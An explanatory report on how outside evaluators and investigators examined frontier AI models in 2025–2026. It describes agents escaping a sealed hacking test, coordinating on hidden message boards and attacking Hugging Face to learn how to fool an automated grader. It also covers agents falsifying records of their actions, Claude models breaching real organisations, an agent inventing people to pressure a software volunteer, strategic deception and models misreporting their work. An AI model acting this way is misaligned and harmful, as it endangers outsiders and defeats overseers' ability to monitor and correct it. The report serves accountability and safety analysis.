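It is hard to say whether OpenAI would have found this without AISI. AISI says information from earlier incidents helped it assess the model's behaviour, and OpenAI knew more than AISI about one of the best-known, its own models' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses how one of its tests, a scenario meant to tempt the model into misbehaving, relates to that attack. On 9 September, six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, according to the card's change log. It isn't clear whether AISI's results had anything to do with the change.

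### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has done more to examine a developer's own evidence, by reviewing Anthropic's risk reports with access to material that the public can't see.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic used "sabotage" to mean harmful actions, such as poisoning the training data of future models, that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR read the unredacted report, an internal review by Anthropic's stress-testing team and samples of test data. It also got permission to talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Opus 4 and advised against releasing it.

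METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but thought the company was too confident that its tests would have exposed a model with harmful goals. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. After Anthropic revised its report, the published review listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones.

One of METR's questions also led Anthropic to correct a mistake. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out and still act on them. Anthropic first told METR that training had put only negligible pressure on this written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

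This is probably the best evidence that an outsider found something the developer would otherwise have missed, because we know what Anthropic believed before METR asked. Anthropic had already answered the question once, and its stress-testing team had drafted its own review of the report. Nothing in METR's account suggests that anyone at Anthropic was about to catch the mistake, though someone might have eventually.

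The March 2026 review covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR put more than two dozen questions to Anthropic and read five passages that the company had redacted from the public version, mostly to protect intellectual property. It again agreed with the main conclusion, that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". (A misaligned action is one that goes against what the developer intended.)

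METR doubted that Anthropic's tests for misalignment were sensitive enough, for two main reasons. A model might recognise a test and behave differently, and other testing had turned up misbehaviour that those tests hadn't caught. METR had some evidence of its own from measuring what the models could do. It found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for the previous model, Opus 4.5. It warned that this comparison is rough because it hadn't checked the two models in the same way.

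Its other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 couldn't do. The company relied mainly on a survey asking 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of them thought so. But three had originally answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five again, and METR accepted in its March review that all of them had then changed their answers to no.

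That turned out to be wrong. Another Anthropic risk report used the same survey to argue that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. When METR reviewed that argument, it learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, as METR (2026) explained in May. METR caught the error only on its second attempt, and a careful colleague at Anthropic could have caught it too, since the staff had the answers all along.

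A bigger problem with the survey was that the most sceptical answer employees could choose was a less than 50% chance of the model reaching the threshold. Someone who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 45%. The survey's title and wording may also have encouraged people to play down the model's abilities, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR recommended a larger sample, more neutral wording and an option for a chance below 1%.

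METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. METR's confidence in its March review had also rested partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. The evidence from public use was valuable, but it didn't exist when Anthropic decided to release the model.

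METR couldn't check everything Anthropic told it. For the 2025 review, it wanted to interview employees to see whether their accounts matched Anthropic's written answers, but it had spoken to only one by the time it published. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power used in training. For the later review, it saw only summaries of how Anthropic had followed up with the five employees.

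Outside review isn't automatic either. The commentator Zvi pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a trust Anthropic set up can request an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

### Would the developer have found it anyway?

Developers could help answer this question by recording the faults they had found before seeing the outsiders' list. Ecologists use a similar comparison to estimate how many fish there are. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see how many of the next catch have marks. If few do, many fish have probably never been caught.

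In the example of the 100 faults, the insiders find 80 and the outsiders find 50. With independent errors, 40 faults appear on both lists. Multiplying the two totals and dividing by the overlap gives an estimate of all the faults in the model:

80 × 50 / 40 = 100

The outsiders found 50 faults, 10 that the developer had missed and 40 that it had already found. Together the two teams have found 90 different faults, so about 10 remain.

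The method fails if the teams share blind spots. In the worst case, all 50 faults the outsiders found are already on the insiders' list, and the estimate becomes 80 × 50 / 50 = 80. The developer would appear to have found everything, although 20 faults remained. A smaller underestimate is likely in practice, because some faults are easy for anyone to find and turn up on both lists.

Even this rough estimate isn't possible from OpenAI's account of its work with AISI, which gives the number of AISI's vulnerability reports but not how many of the problems OpenAI's own testers had already found. OpenAI's claim that outside experts help it "spot issues we might otherwise miss" is plausible, but OpenAI doesn't say how many.

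A more direct approach is to plant faults and see who finds them. Anthropic tried something like this when it trained a model to have a hidden flaw and asked auditors to find it, which they did. METR wasn't very impressed, because the planted behaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger, and it worried more about rare or subtle faults. Planted faults could also help compare insiders with outsiders, especially if a third party made the faults hard to find and kept them secret from both groups.

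## What did the incidents of 2026 show about outside testing and investigation?

In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI escaped their sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. In the test, called ExploitGym, a model must attack a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, known as a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards so that the scores would reflect everything they could do. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

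### The breach of Hugging Face

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in an OpenAI training run leaves a note for other agents on a shared internal service. Others start to do the same. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff trace it to ExploitGym, but the on-call responders advise that the run can continue. |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity knocks out the shared service. OpenAI finds that they had taken control of it, makes repairs and restarts its cyber evaluations. |
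| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and set up a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which locks them out on the 13th. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the test and connect it to Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish separate reports. |

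OpenAI gives most of these dates in its technical report. Hugging Face caught the attack while it was happening. OpenAI didn't, and no outside evaluator helped catch it. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by the time it went public about it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's own data.

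OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. When OpenAI made its repairs in July, its incident-response leaders still didn't realise the agents were communicating on a large scale. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

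### What the outside investigators added

OpenAI brought in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They read the agents' transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning, and the messages the agents left for one another.

In July the public had little idea how many agents were involved in the Hugging Face breach. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but these could have come from one agent or a thousand. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) put the number of agents on the main message board at about 1,200. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

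OpenAI had already described the message boards in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, but the investigators worked out how the agents had divided the work. For a time, one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and other agents passed on parts of their assignments. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own scores, because the results would help the rest. When the attack on Hugging Face began, more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board quickly joined in, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their task.

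The investigators also gave a different account of the motive. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test, and OpenAI's August report also described an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR found that the agents had little need for answers, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to generate the flag for any of their tasks. But they expected an automated grader to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that grader worked so they could fool it.

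OpenAI's version of the test didn't have the stricter grader the agents expected. It checked only the flag, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had generated.

METR's account of the agents' motive seems more convincing than OpenAI's, because it explains why agents that already had the answers carried on. If the agents had wanted only answers, developers could protect the next test by hiding the answers better. That won't be enough if models will go this far to mislead whatever they expect to grade them, because graders are a routine part of AI training.

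The two reports are harder to reconcile on whether the agents tampered with the evidence. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately read. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it had, in which an agent made the record show one action while it took another. The two reports may be describing different records. All the tampering METR noticed was small and looked like practice, but METR couldn't rule out subtler tampering.

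OpenAI could investigate matters that an outsider with six days on site and transcripts from about a week in July couldn't. It found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from this group. Many of these unsolved tasks were probably impossible, because the specified flaw couldn't be used to get the flag. OpenAI also reviewed old training runs and found that cheating and probing of off-limits systems had become more common as training went on, and that training had sometimes rewarded this behavior.

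### Six days on site

OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days. They had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they raised questions about how the data had been chosen, OpenAI invited them back for two more two-day visits. On the last visit it gave them a much larger set, which brought the total to about 1,300. Until then, they had mistaken an agent's name in the messages for a phase of some project. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, their account would have been less detailed and partly wrong.

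Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Nobody could read them all in six days, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free access from OpenAI. The agents produced well over a thousand pages. METR says the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers, and that it probably didn't catch all their errors. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets.

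GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that the model had lied. In March, METR had advised Anthropic to use several models for important reviews, but METR itself relied on one here.

This affects some findings more than others. The number of messages comes from a copy of the board itself. The investigators also tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their senders, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity. The finding about motive depends on interpreting the agents' written reasoning, and the investigators could check only some of those interpretations themselves.

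The investigation's scope is a bigger weakness. OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with METR on seven questions. These covered which models took part, what they did and why, whether they worked together and whether they hid their actions. The questions didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether OpenAI's own investigation was sound or whether its planned repairs would help. For example, METR didn't test OpenAI's claim that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI also hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike did this as one of the experts assisting OpenAI's lawyers.

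METR wanted investigations of this kind to go further. According to The Decoder, it had proposed looking into root causes, such as whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, and acknowledged that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the basic terms of the arrangement. It allowed the investigators to quote 30 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, while their private version had more than 100. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment beyond the free access. But it admits that worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. METR deserves credit for admitting this, and it stands by its conclusions, but readers can't tell how the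 report would have differed without that worry.

### Testers can do harm too

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own cyber evaluations for similar incidents. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

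Irregular, the commercial tester that later assessed GPT-6 Astra, had provided the test environment. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither had noticed the problem since the earliest incident in April.

Claude Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage. It attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real and carried on anyway. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then persuaded itself it was in a simulation. An internal research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it concluded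 that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic reached before publishing hadn't detected anything.

That review missed a case from January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also accessed outsiders' systems during a misconfigured test. Anthropic learned of it only in August. Anthropic had to scan about 481 million transcripts to find all four cases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. When METR reviewed the risks of Opus 4.6 in March, it was partly reassured by weeks of public use without a major incident. The January case doesn't contradict METR, since it happened in a test, but a lack of known incidents is less reassuring if a model can break into somebody's systems without its developer knowing for seven months.

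AISI, the British institute, deliberately gave agents internet access in a hacking exercise, because a real attacker would have it, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test and were aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

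In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer whose approval it needed, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

| Incident | Who set up the test | Who noticed | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, 11–13 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July |
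| Three breaches by Claude models, from April | Irregular, for Anthropic | Anthropic, 23–24 July | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Runs on the live internet, 25–28 July | AISI | AISI, 28 July | AISI, 4 August |

The two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single run, so Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. Anthropic's six bad runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500. The two rates are hard to compare because Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, while AISI counted attempts. AISI's runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found them and used what it had left behind. Still, misbehavior in one in five runs suggests that a capable model with a hard task, no safeguards and an open connection is dangerous enough to need constant monitoring.

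AISI argues that it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour in "a controlled evaluation". But this test was not fully controlled, because an agent tried to trick a real volunteer and it exposed people who had never agreed to take part. The public still learned something new and important about Mythos 5. AISI had never seen a model deceive people so clearly without being prompted to, and Anthropic later admitted that its own audits before release hadn't warned it of misalignment this severe.

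The involvement of other organisations makes it unlikely that the incidents were a stunt to advertise how powerful the new tools were, a possibility that some commentators raised, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Hugging Face went to law enforcement before it knew who had attacked it. GitHub, the site where AISI's agents had approached programmers, confirmed that the agents had broken its rules.

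These incidents don't justify leaving all testing to developers. The largest attack came from a test that OpenAI ran on its own systems. The case in which a developer and an outside firm shared responsibility went unnoticed for about three months. An outside tester brings more skills, but also adds another environment that somebody has to secure.

### What changed afterwards

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It paused external tests of unreleased models for "several weeks" and had resumed them by 31 August, Reuters reported. It also briefly paused some training and its own tests of unreleased models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI had shut down the research model behind the Hugging Face attack and stopped training it.

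Anthropic acknowledged that someone should have checked every route to the internet before the tests began and watched the logs while they ran. It promised stricter checks on the firms that supply its test environments. By the end of August it had drawn up new rules for third-party testers and was moving 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

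Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it had called the three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the set-up was more to blame than the models' own dispositions. Its later assessment, which followed AISI's disclosure, was less reassuring and referred openly to misalignment. Anthropic has since added a test that recreates the conditions of the accident with a deliberately misconfigured hacking task that has no permitted solution. This is a good use of an embarrassing incident, provided the new test is properly sealed off.

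AISI now requires a specific reason for giving an agent internet access, which it previously allowed by default in this kind of exercise. It is also adding finer controls on what agents can reach, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. OpenAI is cutting its research systems off from most of the internet and aims to have AI monitors read agents' reasoning wherever a model can use tools.

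Both Anthropic and AISI turned to METR for an independent review. Anthropic was still planning its review at the end of August, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In July it had discussed giving METR all the transcripts and the ability to run the models involved. METR didn't have that ability at OpenAI, which had locked away the main model and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Running the model lets an investigator put it back in the same situation and see whether it does the same thing, which would test an explanation of its motives much better than reading old transcripts.

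### What testers owe the public

The people put at risk by these tests didn't benefit from them directly and had no say in how they were run. Testers' first duty to them is containment. Safeguards get in the way of measuring what a model can do, so testers have reason to switch them off, but they then have to put something else in their place. Instructions to the model aren't enough. OpenAI's agents knew which flaw they had to use and spent days trying to get round that rule, while the instructions Claude received were false.

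A tester should therefore confirm from inside the environment that it is closed, rather than take a partner's word for it. Someone with the authority to stop the agents should watch them while they run. The 27 June alert reached people at OpenAI who understood where the activity came from, but they let it continue. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This is a sensible default that outside evaluators could also adopt.

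A real objection to strict isolation is that attackers have internet access, so a sealed test may underestimate what a model could do in their hands. Anthropic wants a wider discussion of this trade-off, and AISI hopes that finer controls will preserve most of the realism. But a tester who allows internet access chooses to put strangers at risk to get a better measurement. AISI concedes that it accepted this risk for earlier, weaker models and was too slow to reconsider.

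Testers also have a duty to disclose incidents, first to the people affected. Anthropic found its three cases on a Friday and told the organisations on the Monday. Three days is quick for a corporate announcement, but a company whose passwords have leaked would want to know sooner. All three testers told the public within about a week of understanding what had happened. The much longer delays, of up to seven months, came before anyone had noticed the incidents, and disclosure rules can't shorten those without better monitoring.

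Disclosing incidents promptly also helps other testers. Anthropic started looking for incidents because OpenAI had publicly announced one. But AISI's agents began to misbehave on the live internet on 25 July, four days after that announcement. A tester that hears of a serious incident elsewhere should therefore check its own ongoing tests before continuing them.

When a test harms outsiders, the public needs an investigation that covers the testers' decisions as well as the model's behaviour. METR could explain why hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, but the terms of its investigation didn't allow it to assess why OpenAI's staff had let the June run continue.

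## Do outside findings and warnings change what developers release?

A developer that changes its plans soon after a warning may have unrelated reasons, so timing alone is weak evidence of outside influence. This is especially true for 2026, when incidents and warnings were so frequent that almost any decision came shortly after one. The best evidence is a record of what outsiders found, followed by a statement from the developer that it changed something as a result.

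Even a developer's own statement about whether outsiders influenced a release may be misleading, because the company could credit them to look responsible or leave them out to look in control.

### Four ways a finding can work

In the simplest case, an outsider tells the developer about a fault and the developer fixes it. OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. Such fixes require no publicity or legal power, but the developer has to want to make them.

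Publicity can push a developer to act when it would rather do nothing. If customers or investors learn of a fault, ignoring it becomes more expensive, and this expense is part of the K in the earlier example of the extra week of testing. Employees who learn of a fault can also make it harder to ignore by complaining, signing a petition or leaving. A finding can create legal exposure by giving a government grounds to act or an injured person evidence for a lawsuit. That exposure can force a developer to respond even to a finding it considers trivial.

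| Case | Who raised the problem | What the developer did | Evidence of outside influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Amazon researchers, then the US government | Withdrew the model and added a filter | Strong, though the government's reasoning is unclear |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Apollo Research and Anthropic's own staff | Changed the training before release | Moderate: Anthropic had seen the same behaviour |
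| OpenAI's training pause, August 2026 | Hugging Face and OpenAI | Paused some training for two weeks | Moderate: OpenAI cites the attack and its own tests |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | OpenAI researchers | Called for a slower pace | Weak: timing only |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Future of Life Institute | Some companies had improved their practices | Weak: timing only |
| GPT-6 Astra's cyber limits, September 2026 | OpenAI | Restricted the most advanced functions | None documented |
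| OpenAI's training pause, September 2026 | OpenAI | Paused work that let its best models use tools | None documented |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | Cancelled the release | None documented |

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early version of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception, partly to catch blind spots in its own assessment. Apollo found that the model used strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. In some test scenarios, the model forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading malware. Apollo didn't think the model was capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, but it advised against deploying that version inside or outside the company.

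Anthropic fixed much of the problem before it released Opus 4. The early version tended to obey harmful instructions in its system prompt, the text a business uses to set up a model for its customers. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It thought this was only part of the cause, and it also changed the training in several other ways. In one test, a system prompt told the model to help sell sham medical products. Early versions complied almost every time, while the final version complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

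So Anthropic did not release the model Apollo had warned about, but it is unclear how much the warning mattered. Anthropic says Apollo's results largely matched what its own staff had already seen. It also blames most of the behaviour on the problem with system prompts, and most of Apollo's tests used prompts that told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". Apollo's warning may have made the repair more urgent without telling Anthropic much it didn't already know.

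When Anthropic published the system card, it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It concluded from similar scenarios of its own that Opus 4 now behaved roughly like other models on the market. That may well have been true, but an evaluator who advises against a release should get to test the repaired version.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing advice that made its model look bad. Google and OpenAI had recently drawn criticism for publishing model cards (also called system cards) late or not at all, according to Fortune (2025).

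### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Outsiders had a much larger effect on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off Fable 5 for everybody, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

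The Commerce Department issued the order to suspend access to Fable 5, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the export-control directive cited national security but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past the model's safeguards and prompted it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

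We therefore know who ordered the suspension and probably what prompted it, but not why the government thought the finding was so serious. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the finding down, but anyone with the Amazon report and access to those models could check its claims.

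The US government, AISI and several private firms had also helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Together with Anthropic's staff, they spent thousands of hours on the testing and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, later agreed that both the original and the improved safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department shut down a product whose safeguards its own experts rated highly, although Anthropic doesn't say whether they had reached that view before the order.

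Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. This is a well-documented change in response to an outside finding. But the filter also rejects more harmless programming requests, a drawback that The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* pointed out as well. If Anthropic is right about the other models, its customers got a slightly less useful product and very little extra security.

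A company that can lose its product for 18 days over a minor fault also has more reason to block anything that might look bad and less reason to concentrate on the faults that could do the most damage. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

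The suspension also changed how Anthropic plans to handle later models. It promised government testers expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with Anthropic engineers to help them. It also began drafting a scale for judging jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The scale has four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
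- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily somebody could find it

The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first of these, because weaker models could do the same things. An agreed scale might have prevented the dispute, but governments may be reluctant to use one that developers wrote.

OpenAI soon faced similar pressure. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess the model, then released it to the public on 9 July. CAISI has no power to stop a release, but it is part of the US government, and these two cases suggest that a developer will find it hard to refuse the government.

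### What OpenAI held back

OpenAI made several costly decisions in the late summer of 2026, and outsiders had a documented part in only one of them. On 7 August it said it was delaying GPT-6 Astra because of the model's possible cyber capabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily, so the government doesn't seem to have demanded the delay.

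Later that month OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions, on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, while staff secured their research environments and expanded monitoring. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI gave two reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026): its models' attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the "critical" cyber threshold.

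Hugging Face caught that attack and made it public, so an outsider did contribute to the pause. But Hugging Face was the attack's victim, and OpenAI's own alert would probably have uncovered the attack a few days later. METR's investigation is less likely to have been the cause, because METR published its report eight days after OpenAI announced the pause, though OpenAI may have heard some of the findings earlier.

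In September OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI wanted to stop criminals from using the model to break into well-defended systems, and to contain the model if it took harmful actions on its own. It had promised to work with governments, safety institutes and civil society on releasing such models, so outsiders may have influenced the details. But OpenAI based its decision on its own assessment, which was more alarming than that of Irregular, the commercial tester.

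Later that month an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run and paused all training, evaluation and other work in which its most capable models used tools, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the company resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access. The Australian government and the United Nations had also found OpenAI's agents misbehaving on their websites. Those findings may have made the company more cautious, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

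On 28 September OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and was less likely to leave a job unfinished, but it sometimes misled users about what it had done or went beyond its task without asking. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, in the Free Press Journal, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI didn't name.

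OpenAI faced several outside pressures at the time. AISI had found a related fault in GPT-6 Astra, which sometimes attacked targets outside its task. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general had been suing OpenAI since June, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. These pressures gave OpenAI an extra reason not to launch an agent that oversteps its instructions. But Jain's published explanation mentioned only OpenAI's own tests and standards, and OpenAI said the decision was separate from the training pause.

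The cancellation is good evidence that a developer's own staff can stop a launch, even on the day before its annual developer conference. They may not succeed next time, because OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. The Future of Life Institute has urged the company to remove that power.

The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out seven weeks later. OpenAI reported that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. But it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, according to passages quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This looks similar to one of the faults that led OpenAI to abandon GPT-6.1, although the published results don't show whether it was as severe. OpenAI had also found that the new model resisted jailbreaks less well, and adjusted which requests it refuses. In some tests the model was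 better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, and OpenAI released it knowing all of these results.

### The researchers' petition

OpenAI's researchers had their own reasons to want a slower pace after the attack on Hugging Face, and some of them signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition in July. In September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development and stronger safety measures, as Rai noted. Staff pressure may have contributed to this, but the two reasons OpenAI gave for its August pause didn't include the petition.

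Before the attack, both companies had also endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that these endorsements came with heavy conditions. Several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, would all have to stop at once, on identical terms that others could verify. No company offered to go first. The proposals also didn't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide, so a company could support a pause on these terms without expecting to change anything it does.

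OpenAI's pauses went further, because it stopped some of its training without waiting for rivals. The petition may have made this easier by showing managers that their researchers would accept a delay. We would need internal messages or testimony from managers to know whether it did, and employees may hesitate to provide them after OpenAI's dismissals in October.

### Grades and public complaints

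The AI Safety Index is meant to make safety affect companies' public reputations. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The indicators cover areas such as risk assessment, whistleblower protection and plans for controlling much more powerful AI. Scores run from 0 to 4.3 (A+). The table compares them with the grades from a year earlier in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

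| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) |

Six of the seven companies in both editions improved their scores, but most gains were small, and the set of indicators changed between editions. Compared with the winter 2025 edition, four companies' grades fell and only Meta's rose.

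Some companies improved their practices. Google DeepMind, for example, extended its safety policy to cover manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment, and Meta published a more detailed one. The index's list of improvements includes no statement from a company that its grade prompted a change. The institute also notes that companies were updating their policies as American and European legal deadlines approached, and those deadlines seem a more likely cause. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, so they care at least a little about their reputation.

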